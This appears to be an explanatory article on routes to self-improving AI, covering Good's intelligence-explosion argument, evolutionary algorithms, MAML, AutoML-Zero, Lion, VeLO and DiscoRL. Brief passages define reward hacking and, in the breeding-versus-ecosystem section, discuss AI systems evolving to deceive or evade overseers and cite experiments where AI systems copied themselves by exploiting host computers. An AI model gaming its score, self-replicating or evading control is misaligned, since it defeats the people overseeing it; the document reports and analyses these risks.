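# Evolutionary Algorithms and Metalearning as Routes to Self-Improving AI, and Why Deployed Systems Still Depend on Human-Driven Updates

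## What self-improvement, evolution and metalearning mean

Self-improving artificial intelligence is software that makes itself, or its successors, better at its work without a human designing each change. The idea dates back to at least the 1950s. Two of the oldest methods proposed for it are evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and make varied copies of the best ones, and metalearning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster.

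Most AI systems in public use improve when their developer replaces one set of weights with a better one. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour, and training adjusts them. During training, the developer saves versions of the weights, called checkpoints, tests some of them and releases one. The released weights are frozen, meaning that they do not change while the system is in use, even if a user corrects a mistake.

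A self-improving system would find its own faults, make a change, check that the change helped, and keep it. People use "self-improvement" for several versions of this process, which differ widely in what changes.

The smallest kind of self-improvement is improving an answer within one session. A language model can draft a proof, find an error in it and write a better draft, or learn a new notation from three examples in the user's message. Researchers call adaptation to the input "in-context learning." Neither process changes the model's weights, and the improvement is lost when the session ends.

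An agent can also change its scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around a language model that make it an agent. For example, it can save a note on how to run a project's tests and read it the next week, so the improvement lasts beyond one session. People can read and delete such a note more easily than they can find and remove something a network has learned.

A deeper form of self-improvement changes the model's weights. Continual learning is the attempt to do this repeatedly from new experience while keeping earlier abilities. An even deeper form changes the procedure that produces the weights, including the learning algorithm, the training data and the network design. A better procedure benefits every model later trained with it, but testing one is slow because it requires training a model.

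### One improvement or a chain of them

A system can modify itself without starting a chain of improvements. An optimising compiler, which translates source code into fast machine code, can compile its own source. The new compiler runs faster but produces the same translations, so a second round gains nothing. In recursive self-improvement, each change must also make the system better at making the next one.

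The classic argument that such a chain could run away comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) then distinguished between a machine designing its successor and a machine improving itself, for instance by becoming larger. He suggested self-improvement as a way around a selfish machine's reluctance to be replaced.

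The best-known version of the self-improvement argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would need to build only the first ultraintelligent machine.

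Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who analyses the problem in terms of returns on reinvested intelligence, notes that many have since questioned Good's claim. Good's machine is by definition a better designer than people are, but the definition doesn't determine the size of each further improvement. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never reaches 20. If each instead adds a tenth more than the one before, the total passes 11,000 after fifty rounds. Both systems keep improving themselves forever, but only the second produces an intelligence explosion. Finding out which pattern AI research follows requires evidence beyond Good's argument.

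Companies use "recursive" to mean different things. The Associated Press reported in September 2026, in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, that some count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others mean a fully autonomous process. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not yet passed peer review, use a stricter standard that repeated optimisation alone does not meet. They find systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but do not find reliably accelerating improvement. A direct test of recursion would give the old and new versions of a system the same improvement task and computing budget, and compare the gains.

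### The evolutionary loop

Evolution is an obvious candidate for a process that improves things without an engineer, since it produced animals that way. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave minimal conditions for evolution that don't require genes or cells. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, restates them: individuals vary, the variation affects their fitness, and their descendants inherit it.

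An evolutionary algorithm reproduces the conditions for evolution in a computer. Say an engineer wants a short program that predicts house prices. She randomly generates a hundred candidate programs, called the population. An evaluator is the program, benchmark, model or person that scores a proposed change. Here, it runs each candidate on a thousand past sales and measures its error. The score the algorithm uses to select candidates is called fitness. The algorithm deletes the worst fifty and copies the best fifty with small variations, perhaps turning an addition into a multiplication or splicing in a line from another survivor. Then the evaluator scores the new hundred and the loop repeats, without anyone needing to know why a change helped.

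Several people developed forms of evolutionary algorithm independently. In the 1960s, Lawrence Fogel evolved simple prediction machines in the United States, and Ingo Rechenberg developed evolution strategies in Berlin. An evolution strategy perturbs a vector of numbers at random and moves it towards the perturbations that scored well. At the University of Michigan, John Holland developed genetic algorithms, in which recombining two parents is central, and he described them in a 1975 book.

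The score must distinguish better programs from worse ones. If all hundred programs fail equally badly, selection has no basis for choosing among them. The score must also measure what the engineer wants, because selection favours anything that raises it. If the file of past sales accidentally includes the sale prices in a column the programs can read, a program that copies that column gets perfect fitness but is useless for predicting the prices of next year's houses. Raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

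Evolutionary search also needs many trials, because most random changes to a working program break it. If one change in a thousand helps, each gain takes about a thousand evaluations on average. At one second per evaluation, this takes 17 minutes. If every evaluation means training a large model for a month, it takes 83 years, unless the engineer can run trials in parallel or find a quicker test. Much of the research on evolving AI systems is about shortening this search, by making trials quicker or the proposed changes less random.

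The changes must also be heritable. If each generation were drawn at random, the algorithm would only be sampling repeatedly and keeping the best result. Copying from survivors lets a small gain in one generation become the starting point for the next.

### Metalearning as two nested loops

Metalearning puts one learning process inside another. The inner loop learns one task at a time. The outer loop measures how well the inner loop does across many tasks and adjusts how it learns, for example by changing its starting point or its update rule. The outer loop can itself be an evolutionary algorithm. In his 1987 thesis at the Technical University of Munich, an early work on metalearning, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying evolutionary search to search methods as well as to solutions.

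A simpler and very widely known method keeps an ordinary inner loop and learns only where it should begin. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, called it MAML. Write θ for the network's weights and Lᵢ for the loss on task i, a number that is lower when the network does better. The inner loop takes one step of gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

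θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here α is the size of the step. The outer loop then changes the starting weights so as to reduce the loss *after* that step, added up over the tasks, with its own step size β:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

In practice, the inner loop uses a few examples from a task, and the outer loop uses new examples from the same task. The inner loop's test error is therefore the outer loop's training error.

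An example with a single weight, θ, shows the effect. Each task has the loss k(θ−a)²/2, where a is the correct value of θ and k sets how steeply the loss rises away from it. Task A has k = 1 and a = 0, and task B has k = 9 and a = 10. The inner loop takes one step of size 0.1.

Ordinary joint training minimizes the total loss on both tasks before any further training. Because task B is nine times as steep, the minimum is close to B's optimum, at θ = 9. MAML instead minimizes the total loss after one gradient step on each task. The step multiplies the distance to the task's optimum by 1 − 0.1k, where k is the task's steepness. This factor is 0.1 for task B and 0.9 for task A, so the step closes 90% of the gap on B but only 10% on A. The total loss after the step is therefore 0.405θ² + 0.045(θ−10)², which is lowest at θ = 1.

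| Start | Total loss before the step | Task A after | Task B after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, θ = 9 | 45 | 32.805 | 0.045 | 32.85 |
| MAML, θ = 1 | 365 | 0.405 | 3.645 | 4.05 |

Before any learning, MAML's starting point is about eight times worse than the one from joint training. It does better after learning because it is close to the solution of the task on which learning is slow, while the inner loop can quickly learn the steep task. With enough inner steps, both starting points would reach the solutions to both tasks, so MAML's advantage exists only when data or time for the new task is limited.

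To find θ = 1, the outer loop has to account for how the inner step changes when the start changes, which means taking a gradient through a gradient. Finn and colleagues also tried an approximation that skips this and needs less computation. In the example above, it would settle at θ = 5, with a total loss of 11.25 after the step, which is better than joint training but much worse than the full method. On real networks, they reported state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks for classifying images from a few examples, and faster learning in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. Their method substantially outperformed ordinary pretraining as a starting point.

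The same two tasks also illustrate catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on something new. A model at θ = 0 is perfect at task A. Training it on task B until θ = 10 raises its loss on task A to 50, because a single weight cannot fit both tasks at once. Large networks have far more weights, but their tasks share them, so forgetting still occurs. MAML avoids it only by returning to the saved starting point before each new task. It learns to adapt quickly but does not accumulate what it learns on each task.

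MAML is not recursive either. Its outer loop improves the starting point of the inner loop, but the outer loop stays fixed. A third loop could improve the outer loop, but that loop would then be fixed. Schmidhuber's answer to this problem was the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

### Breeding and ecosystems

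In all of this, a person chose the tasks and the score. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, asked in an April 2026 *PNAS* paper what would happen if people no longer did this. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In an ecosystem, whatever survives and copies itself becomes more common, whether or not anyone wants it to.

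The house-price programs are livestock in this sense because they reproduce only when the algorithm copies them. The paper's example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation that Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how self-replicating programs competed there for memory and processor time, without a programmed goal. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive part of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed.

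Breeding AI may not stay as safe as breeding cattle. Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at escaping from the farm, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive or evade the people in charge of it. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that defeat the control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

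Boudry disagrees about how near the danger is. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he accepts that evolution can produce selfish digital creatures as well as biological ones, but argues that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Breeders with foresight can select for docility, as they did with dogs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. This is a serious objection, but it applies equally to models that nobody evolved. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They concede that this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution. Still, the experiments weaken the assumption that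 humans will control reproduction by default.

The boundary is not yet precise enough to regulate by. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds for when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls. Human control can also be partial. In the model of *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), people no longer write the changes, but they control the fitness function and so decide which lineages get computing resources. The programs themselves determine what kinds of descendants they produce.

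"Self-improving" is therefore too coarse a label to describe a particular system in much detail. Answering five questions gives a fuller description, illustrated here with MAML.

1. **What changes?** In MAML, the starting weights. Elsewhere it may be a prompt, a scaffold or a learning algorithm.
2. **Who or what proposes the change?** Gradient descent does in MAML. In an evolutionary algorithm it may be random mutation, or a language model that writes the variants.
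3. **What scores it?** MAML uses the loss on fresh examples after the inner step. A score that a system can raise by cheating will sooner or later reward cheating.
4. **What lasts?** The starting point survives from task to task, and each task's adapted weights do not.
5. **What do people still supply?** For MAML, the network, the range of tasks, the loss function, the outer loop's update rule and the decision to stop training and use the result.

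## Evolved learning algorithms: AutoML-Zero and the Lion optimiser

MAML learns the starting point for gradient descent, but people wrote gradient descent and designed the network it trains. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues at Google tried the more ambitious idea of evolving the whole learning algorithm, starting from empty programs and high-school mathematics. Three years later, an overlapping group used a similar search to find Lion, a rule for updating a network's weights.

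### AutoML-Zero: evolving an algorithm from nothing

Each candidate in AutoML-Zero is a short program made of three functions. Setup writes initial values into a small memory. Predict reads an example and computes an answer. Learn then reads the correct answer and can change the memory. The memory can hold numbers, vectors and matrices, so a program could store a network's weights there, but it doesn't have to.

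The functions consist of instructions such as "multiply this matrix by that vector" or "take the sine of this number." The researchers chose 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school and left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

To score a program, the evaluator clears the memory and runs Setup once. It then goes through the training examples one at a time, running Predict and then Learn on each. Finally, it runs only Predict on new examples and measures the error. A program's fitness is its median result over several tasks.

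The search starts with a population of 100 to 1,000 empty programs. In each cycle, it deletes the oldest program, picks ten others at random, copies the best of the ten, and usually mutates the copy. A mutation can insert or delete one instruction, replace a whole function with random instructions, or change one detail of an instruction, such as a constant or a memory address. Because the search deletes the oldest program rather than the worst, a program that scored well once by luck is eventually deleted, and its line survives only if its copies also score well.

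Working programs were extremely rare. On the easiest test, linear regression (learning to predict a number as a weighted sum of other numbers), random search found only one acceptable program in every 10 million, even though the researchers had fixed the programs' length and supplied only the necessary operations. On slightly harder tasks the rate fell as low as one in a trillion. AutoML-Zero tested up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, so one core would need at least three years to test a trillion. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its lead grew with the difficulty of the task.

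For nonlinear tasks, where random search found nothing, the researchers generated data with small "teacher" networks that had random weights. When they evolved programs on one such task, the best program contained the teacher's weights as constants, so it predicted well without learning anything. When they used 100 tasks with different weights, no set of constants could fit them all, and evolution produced a two-layer neural network that learned by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight contributes to the error. Metalearning needs a variety of tasks because, with only one, the outer loop can encode that task's solution instead of a method for learning it.

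The researchers limited the search that rediscovered backpropagation to the operations a two-layer network uses, which makes the result less surprising. They then ran a search with nearly the full list of operations on 10,000 parallel processes. Each task was to tell apart two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. The evolved programs beat a two-layer network on unseen pairs of classes in 13 of 20 runs. On full-size images, the best evolved program scored 84.06%, against 82.22% for a two-layer network tuned with the same total amount of computation. The evolved program used several techniques that researchers had already invented, such as adding noise to the inputs and scaling each gradient to a fixed length.

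Evolution also adapted the algorithms to their training conditions. When programs had 10 passes through the data, all 30 searches evolved a learning rate that fell over time, which helps training settle quickly. Only 3 of 30 searches did so when programs had 100 passes.

Real and colleagues still designed much of AutoML-Zero themselves. They chose the three functions, the operations, the tasks and the score, and wrote the loop that feeds in one example at a time, which ruled out techniques that work on batches. The search space also could not express convolution, which was crucial to the best image models of the time.

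The evolved programs still needed editing by hand after the search. A program might set its learning rate to the square of some vector because that happened to give a good value on the search tasks. The value would be wrong on a new task, so the researchers had to find such lines and replace them with constants they could tune.

### Lion: evolving only the update rule

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for something narrower. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The usual choice for large models is AdamW, which keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its recent gradients g and v of their squares:

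m ← β₁m + (1−β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1−β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η(m/(√v + ε) + λθ)

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the weight decay, a steady pull towards zero. The β values, between 0 and 1, set how slowly the averages change. Dividing by √v gives weights with large gradients and weights with small gradients steps of similar size. (This version omits a correction that AdamW makes early in training.)

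The search started from AdamW rather than from empty programs, and built update rules from 45 mathematical functions. The researchers also tried random search, but the best of 2 million random programs was much worse than AdamW.

To keep trials short, the search for Lion tested each rule by training a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU, Google's AI chip. Each run of the search used 100 TPUs for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Software detected programs equivalent to earlier ones, so only about a tenth needed a test. Five runs starting from AdamW, and another round starting from the best program they found, took about 3,000 TPU-days in total.

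The models the researchers cared about took over 10,000 times as much computation to train as the small ones, and many rules did not transfer to them. As a search went on, its best rules often kept improving on the small tasks but got worse on larger ones, just as a model can overfit its training data. So the researchers tested promising rules on a task ten times larger, then tested those that beat the baseline on one a hundred times larger.

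The rule that survived was cluttered, and people cleaned it up. They deleted a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program overwrote before using it, and an arcsine and a clipping step that made no difference to quality. One group of lines divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way of taking its sign. The program also updated its stored average in two steps. With rounded constants, the steps come to 1.1(0.9v + 0.1g) − 0.1g, which simplifies to 0.99v + 0.01g, an ordinary running average. The result was Lion:

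c = β₁m + (1−β₁)g

θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1−β₂)g

Suppose m = −0.1, the new gradient is g = 0.2 and β₁ = 0.9. Then c = −0.09 + 0.02 = −0.07. Its sign is −1, so without weight decay the weight rises by η. It would rise by the same amount if c were −7, because Lion uses only the sign of c.

Lion is also slow to change direction. With its default β₂ of 0.99, m moves only to −0.097. If the gradient stayed at 0.2, Lion would keep raising the weight for 30 steps before reversing. AdamW, with its usual β₁ of 0.9, would reverse on the fourth step.

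Lion stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two, so it needs less memory. Training one image model took at least 16 chips with AdamW, but Chen and colleagues trained it on 8 with Lion. Lion also raised the accuracy of some image models by up to two percentage points, and in one comparison it matched AdamW with a fifth of the pretraining computation. Google has used Lion to train the system that predicts clicks on search ads.

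The gains on language were smaller. The researchers trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters (weights) with Lion and with Adafactor, a hand-designed optimiser that also saves memory. They saw no difference in how well the models predicted text, although the models trained with Lion did slightly better on downstream tests. They suggest that the choice of optimiser matters less when the dataset is huge and high-quality.

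Hand-designed optimisers had used the sign of the gradient as early as 1993, but Lion's combination of two averaging rates was new. Simpler versions with one rate did worse than AdamW on image classification, so the combination mattered. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates but kept some of Adam's other terms. Its trials lasted only 500 training steps, so its winner may suit short runs better than long ones.

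### VeLO: a neural network as the optimiser

Lion's formula is three lines that a person can read and understand. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network instead. It takes in gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and outputs a change for every weight. Because running a large network for each of a model's millions of weights would be far too slow, VeLO runs one larger network per layer or other block of weights, and that network generates a tiny one to calculate the individual changes.

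In the inner loop, VeLO trained a small model from start to finish. The outer loop used evolution strategies to adjust VeLO's weights so that the next models would finish with a lower loss. The models included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers. Metatraining took four weeks and about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly 40 times the compute of the Lion search, ignoring differences between chips.

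The researchers tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each taking less than an hour to train on a single chip. VeLO was faster than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on every task and more than four times as fast on about half of them, even though the researchers tried 15 learning rates for Adam. On over 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of a stronger hand-designed optimiser.

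VeLO failed when the work differed too much from its training tasks. It fell behind on models above about 500 million parameters, and its training of an 8-billion-parameter language model was unstable. It got worse on runs longer than 200,000 steps, the maximum length used in its own training. It also performed poorly when used to continue training a finished model, which developers often need to do. In one reinforcement-learning test, VeLO was used to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, but the robot learned only to stand still.

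An independent test at the University of Edinburgh was more damaging because it cast doubt on VeLO's advantage on models of ordinary size. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers, which they left untuned, on four tasks from a standard benchmark. VeLO was neither consistently better nor faster.

Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The user has to specify the number of training steps in advance, and this number made a large difference. VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the shorter of two step counts on an advertising dataset, and only with the longer one on a molecular dataset. The case for spending 4,000 TPU-months on an optimiser is that it will save more than that on later training runs, which it can do only if it works reliably on new tasks.

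### Has search beaten design?

Developers of large models who publish their methods mostly use two optimisers designed by people, AdamW and Muon, which suggests that search has not beaten design. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba devised Adam, and Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter changed how it handles weight decay to make AdamW. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and the developers of Kimi K2 trained it with a variant of Muon in 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other large models pretrained with Muon. It notes that developers who use Muon usually still train some of the weights with AdamW, such as those that turn words into vectors.

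Lion reduces each number in its update to its sign, and Muon does something similar to a whole matrix. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ set directions and Σ contains the strength with which the matrix acts along each one. Muon averages the gradients of a weight matrix and replaces the result with approximately UVᵀ, which makes all the nonzero strengths equal. For a matrix containing a single nonzero number, UVᵀ is that number's sign.

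Many claims that a new optimiser is twice as fast as AdamW rest on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) that changing only the learning rate in one popular AdamW recipe could double its speed. They tuned eleven optimisers separately, including Lion, whose best weight decay was about six times AdamW's. After tuning, Lion and the other methods that treat each weight individually were about as fast as AdamW. Muon and other methods that work on whole matrices were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

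Like Wen and colleagues, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found no advantage for Lion on their larger language models. They trained 2,900 models for their Swiss benchmark, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. On the smallest models, Lion could beat AdamW when given a large batch of examples at each step or a slower start to training, but it scaled poorly at 720 million parameters. The two groups disagree about Muon, which did worse than some hand-designed variants of AdamW in the Swiss tests. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size and tuning.

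Muon's lead also depends on whether the optimisers are given equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares it with AdamW on small language and image models. Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. On the language models, however, AdamW did better with equal training time, because the standard version of Muon spent over half of that time on its own calculations. A better implementation would narrow that gap. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that cut the extra computation to under 10%.

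So search has matched human design in training language models and may have beaten it on some image tasks, but it has not produced the optimiser that is displacing AdamW. One likely reason is the search space. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space favoured rules similar to existing ones and lacked the functions needed for advanced matrix methods such as Shampoo, a forerunner of Muon. No amount of extra computation would have let the search find those methods. In defence of search, one could fairly argue that 3,000 TPU-days is little compared with decades of human research, and that newer searches, in which a language model writes the variants, can draw on much of that research.

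Learned optimisers have improved since VeLO. *PyLO* (2025) reports that VeLO itself reached a lower loss than Adam on a language model of 355 million parameters, which is within the range where its creators had said it worked. *Celo2* (2026) reports an optimiser that beats VeLO on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters after orders of magnitude less metatraining. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) reports that an optimiser metatrained on only four tiny image tasks beat well-tuned AdamW on every task tried and was competitive with Muon on language models. If independent tests confirm this, it would answer much of the Edinburgh criticism. The method still relies on human design, however, because it uses a hand-designed optimiser as an "expert" during metatraining. Muon was the expert that worked best for the strongest version.

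## A metalearned reinforcement-learning rule: DiscoRL

Lion and VeLO turn a gradient into changes in a network's weights, but someone still has to choose the loss that the gradient comes from. For an image classifier, the loss follows from the correct labels. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives only rewards, and researchers have spent decades working out how it should learn from them. DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, replaces much of their work with a neural network trained by metalearning.

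In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and is trained to collect as much reward as possible. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The points arrive well after the paddle movement that earned them, so the learning algorithm must determine which earlier actions led to them.

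Most hand-designed algorithms train a value function, which predicts the agent's future reward. Suppose an agent predicts 5 more points, then earns 1 and predicts another 6. The algorithm moves the first prediction towards 7 without waiting for the game to end. Learning one prediction from a later one is called bootstrapping. DQN, a DeepMind algorithm from the 2010s, learns a value for each action this way and usually picks the action with the highest value.

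### The Learned Policy Gradient

DiscoRL's predecessor was the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used it to test whether metalearning could find a whole update rule, including what the agent should predict. LPG is a neural network that reads an agent's recent experience and outputs how the agent's policy should change. Besides its policy, the agent outputs 30 numbers for each situation. The researchers gave these numbers no meaning, but LPG also outputs targets for them, so the outer loop could find a use for them.

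The researchers trained LPG on grid worlds, where agents collect objects, and on simple chains of situations in which the first action determines a reward at the end. The 30 numbers came to encode future reward, and LPG learned to use later predictions to update earlier ones. These were learned versions of value functions and bootstrapping. A variant with a hand-designed value function did much worse.

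LPG also beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of its training environments. It could train agents to play some Atari games, though it had been trained only on toy problems.

### How DiscoRL learns a rule

DiscoRL uses the same basic approach with richer predictions and much harder games. In *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a large population of agents learns in parallel, each in its own environment. The agents all share one update rule, a neural network called the meta-network.

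Each agent outputs its policy, π, and two sets of predictions with no preset meaning. One set, y, depends on the current situation, and the other, z, also depends on the action. The meta-network processes a short stretch of play in reverse, so later rewards can affect the targets for earlier actions. It receives the agent's outputs, the rewards and a signal when a game ends, but not the images on the screen. The same rule can therefore train agents with different inputs and controls.

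The meta-network outputs a target for each of the agent's outputs, written with a hat. The agent's loss is its distance D from those targets:

L = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + auxiliary terms

Gradient descent on this loss changes the agent's weights, θ. This is the inner loop. At first the meta-network's weights are random, so the agents learn nothing useful from its targets.

The outer loop improves the targets by calculating how a small change in the meta-network would have affected the agents' later rewards. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, and only the left one hides a reward of 1. It starts by choosing left half the time. At each update, the meta-network outputs a target t for the probability of choosing left, and the agent moves a tenth of the way towards it. After one update the probability is 0.45 + 0.1t, and after two it is 0.405 + 0.19t. This probability equals the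 agent's expected reward, so raising t by 0.1 would add 0.019 to the expected reward after two updates. The outer loop therefore adjusts the meta-network to raise t.

Other agents have the reward behind the right-hand door, so a rule that always favoured left would fail them. The outer loop has to find weights that favour whichever action led to a reward. Writing η for the meta-network's weights and J for the expected reward, it uses the chain rule:

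dJ/dη = (dθ/dη)(dJ/dθ)

The first factor measures how the updated agent depends on the meta-network, and the second measures how the reward depends on the agent. Calculating the first factor requires differentiating through the agent's updates. Standard software stores the intermediate results of each update, so memory use grows with the number of updates. To limit memory use, the outer loop differentiates through only a short window of updates at a time.

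Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, found a more efficient way to do the calculation, and DiscoRL used it. Second derivatives are the same whichever order they are taken in, so the software can calculate part of the result in a forward pass, without storing everything for a backward pass. In a representative test, the method cut the memory in active use by up to 95% and the running time by 25%.

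Oh and colleagues found that the agents' extra predictions carried information about events a moderate time ahead, including large rewards and the future entropy of the policy, meaning how evenly the agent would spread its choices among actions. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, adds that the predictions drew on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value function did. Changing later predictions changed the current targets, so DiscoRL had learned to bootstrap. Researchers still can't say what each prediction means.

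### Results and computing cost

The researchers produced two rules, named after the number of environments used to discover them. They used 57 Atari games to discover Disco57. For Disco103, they added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. In the table, which follows *Paper Notes*, "new" means that the benchmark was not used to discover the rule.

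| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Beat earlier published rules | Similar to Disco57 |
| ProcGen | New: beat published methods | Better than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | New: competitive | New: human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | New: third on the 2021 competition leaderboard | New: better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | New: below Disco103 | New: close to the best published result |

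Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. This is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games don't dominate. The agents in this test started from scratch, but the outer loop had already tuned the rule on the same games, so the results on new benchmarks are better evidence that the rule is general. In NetHack, Disco57 placed third without the extra rewards or subtasks that people often design for that game.

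DiscoRL also worked for agents that had many more weights and trained on much more data than those used to discover it, whereas VeLO became unreliable on large models. Disco103's advantage over Disco57 suggests that varied environments help, but the researchers also increased the population from 128 agents to 206 and used nearly twice as much computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

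Finding Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores, and finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores. The best version of Disco57 appeared after about 600 million steps per game, the equivalent of three ordinary Atari experiments on each. If the new rule works well enough elsewhere to replace hand-designed rules, this is a small effort compared with the years people have spent designing them.

People still chose much of the system, including the environments and rewards, the form of both networks, the distance measure and the outer loop's objective of maximising reward. They also kept a hand-designed value function. *disco-torch*, a community version of the software, calculates advantages (how much better an action did than expected) and feeds them to the meta-network. Unlike LPG, DiscoRL therefore didn't have to rediscover value functions.

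The discovered rule is also fixed. DeepMind released Disco103's weights, and they don't change when a user trains agents with them. As with MAML, the outer loop is fixed too, so finding a better rule takes another discovery run.

### Tests and alternatives since publication

Disco103 doesn't always beat older algorithms. In *GREMLIN*, independent researcher Gaspard (2026) tested it against DQN on six games, using small agents and only 4 million steps of training. DQN had the higher average score on four of them. In Breakout, DQN scored 9.18 and Disco103 scored 1.55, while in Qbert, DQN scored 409 and Disco103 scored 874. These results don't contradict DeepMind's, because the Atari agents read the console's memory instead of images and DiscoRL's published tests used much longer training. But they suggest DQN may be the better choice for someone with limited compute.

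Gaspard also ran the discovery process from scratch on sixteen games whose dynamics and rewards came from neural networks with random weights. Such games could provide almost unlimited training environments. After 225 million steps, the new rule did better than its random starting point on all 26 games tested, but worse than DQN on the six of them designed by people. Disco57 had needed about 34 billion steps, roughly 150 times as many, so it is unclear whether the random games or the short training limited the new rule's performance.

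A comparison of learning rules can also mislead if the agents store different amounts of past experience. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, trained agents to catch a falling ball and then reversed the controls. Agents trained with Disco103 appeared to recover much better than those trained with DQN. But when both had equally large stores of past experience, DQN did slightly better, and its lead grew when Luo emptied the stores at the reversal. Outdated experience had been impairing DQN's recovery, and Disco103's apparent advantage came mostly from the experimental setup.

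Disco103 was developed using agents that played alone, so working with other learning agents is a new kind of problem for it. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, compared it with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO's agents scored 18.49 with their training partners but 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. In a short navigation task, however, a Disco103 team improved, but the Disco103 agent got slightly worse when paired with the original, untrained version of its partner.

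A language model can also automate the design of update rules by rewriting their code. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to three hand-designed algorithms and improved the average score in all 26 combinations of algorithm and task. The median gain ranged from 32% to 84%, depending on the algorithm. These gains partly reflect weak starting points, since the median gain was only 2.6% on nine tasks where the researchers started from stronger open-source code.

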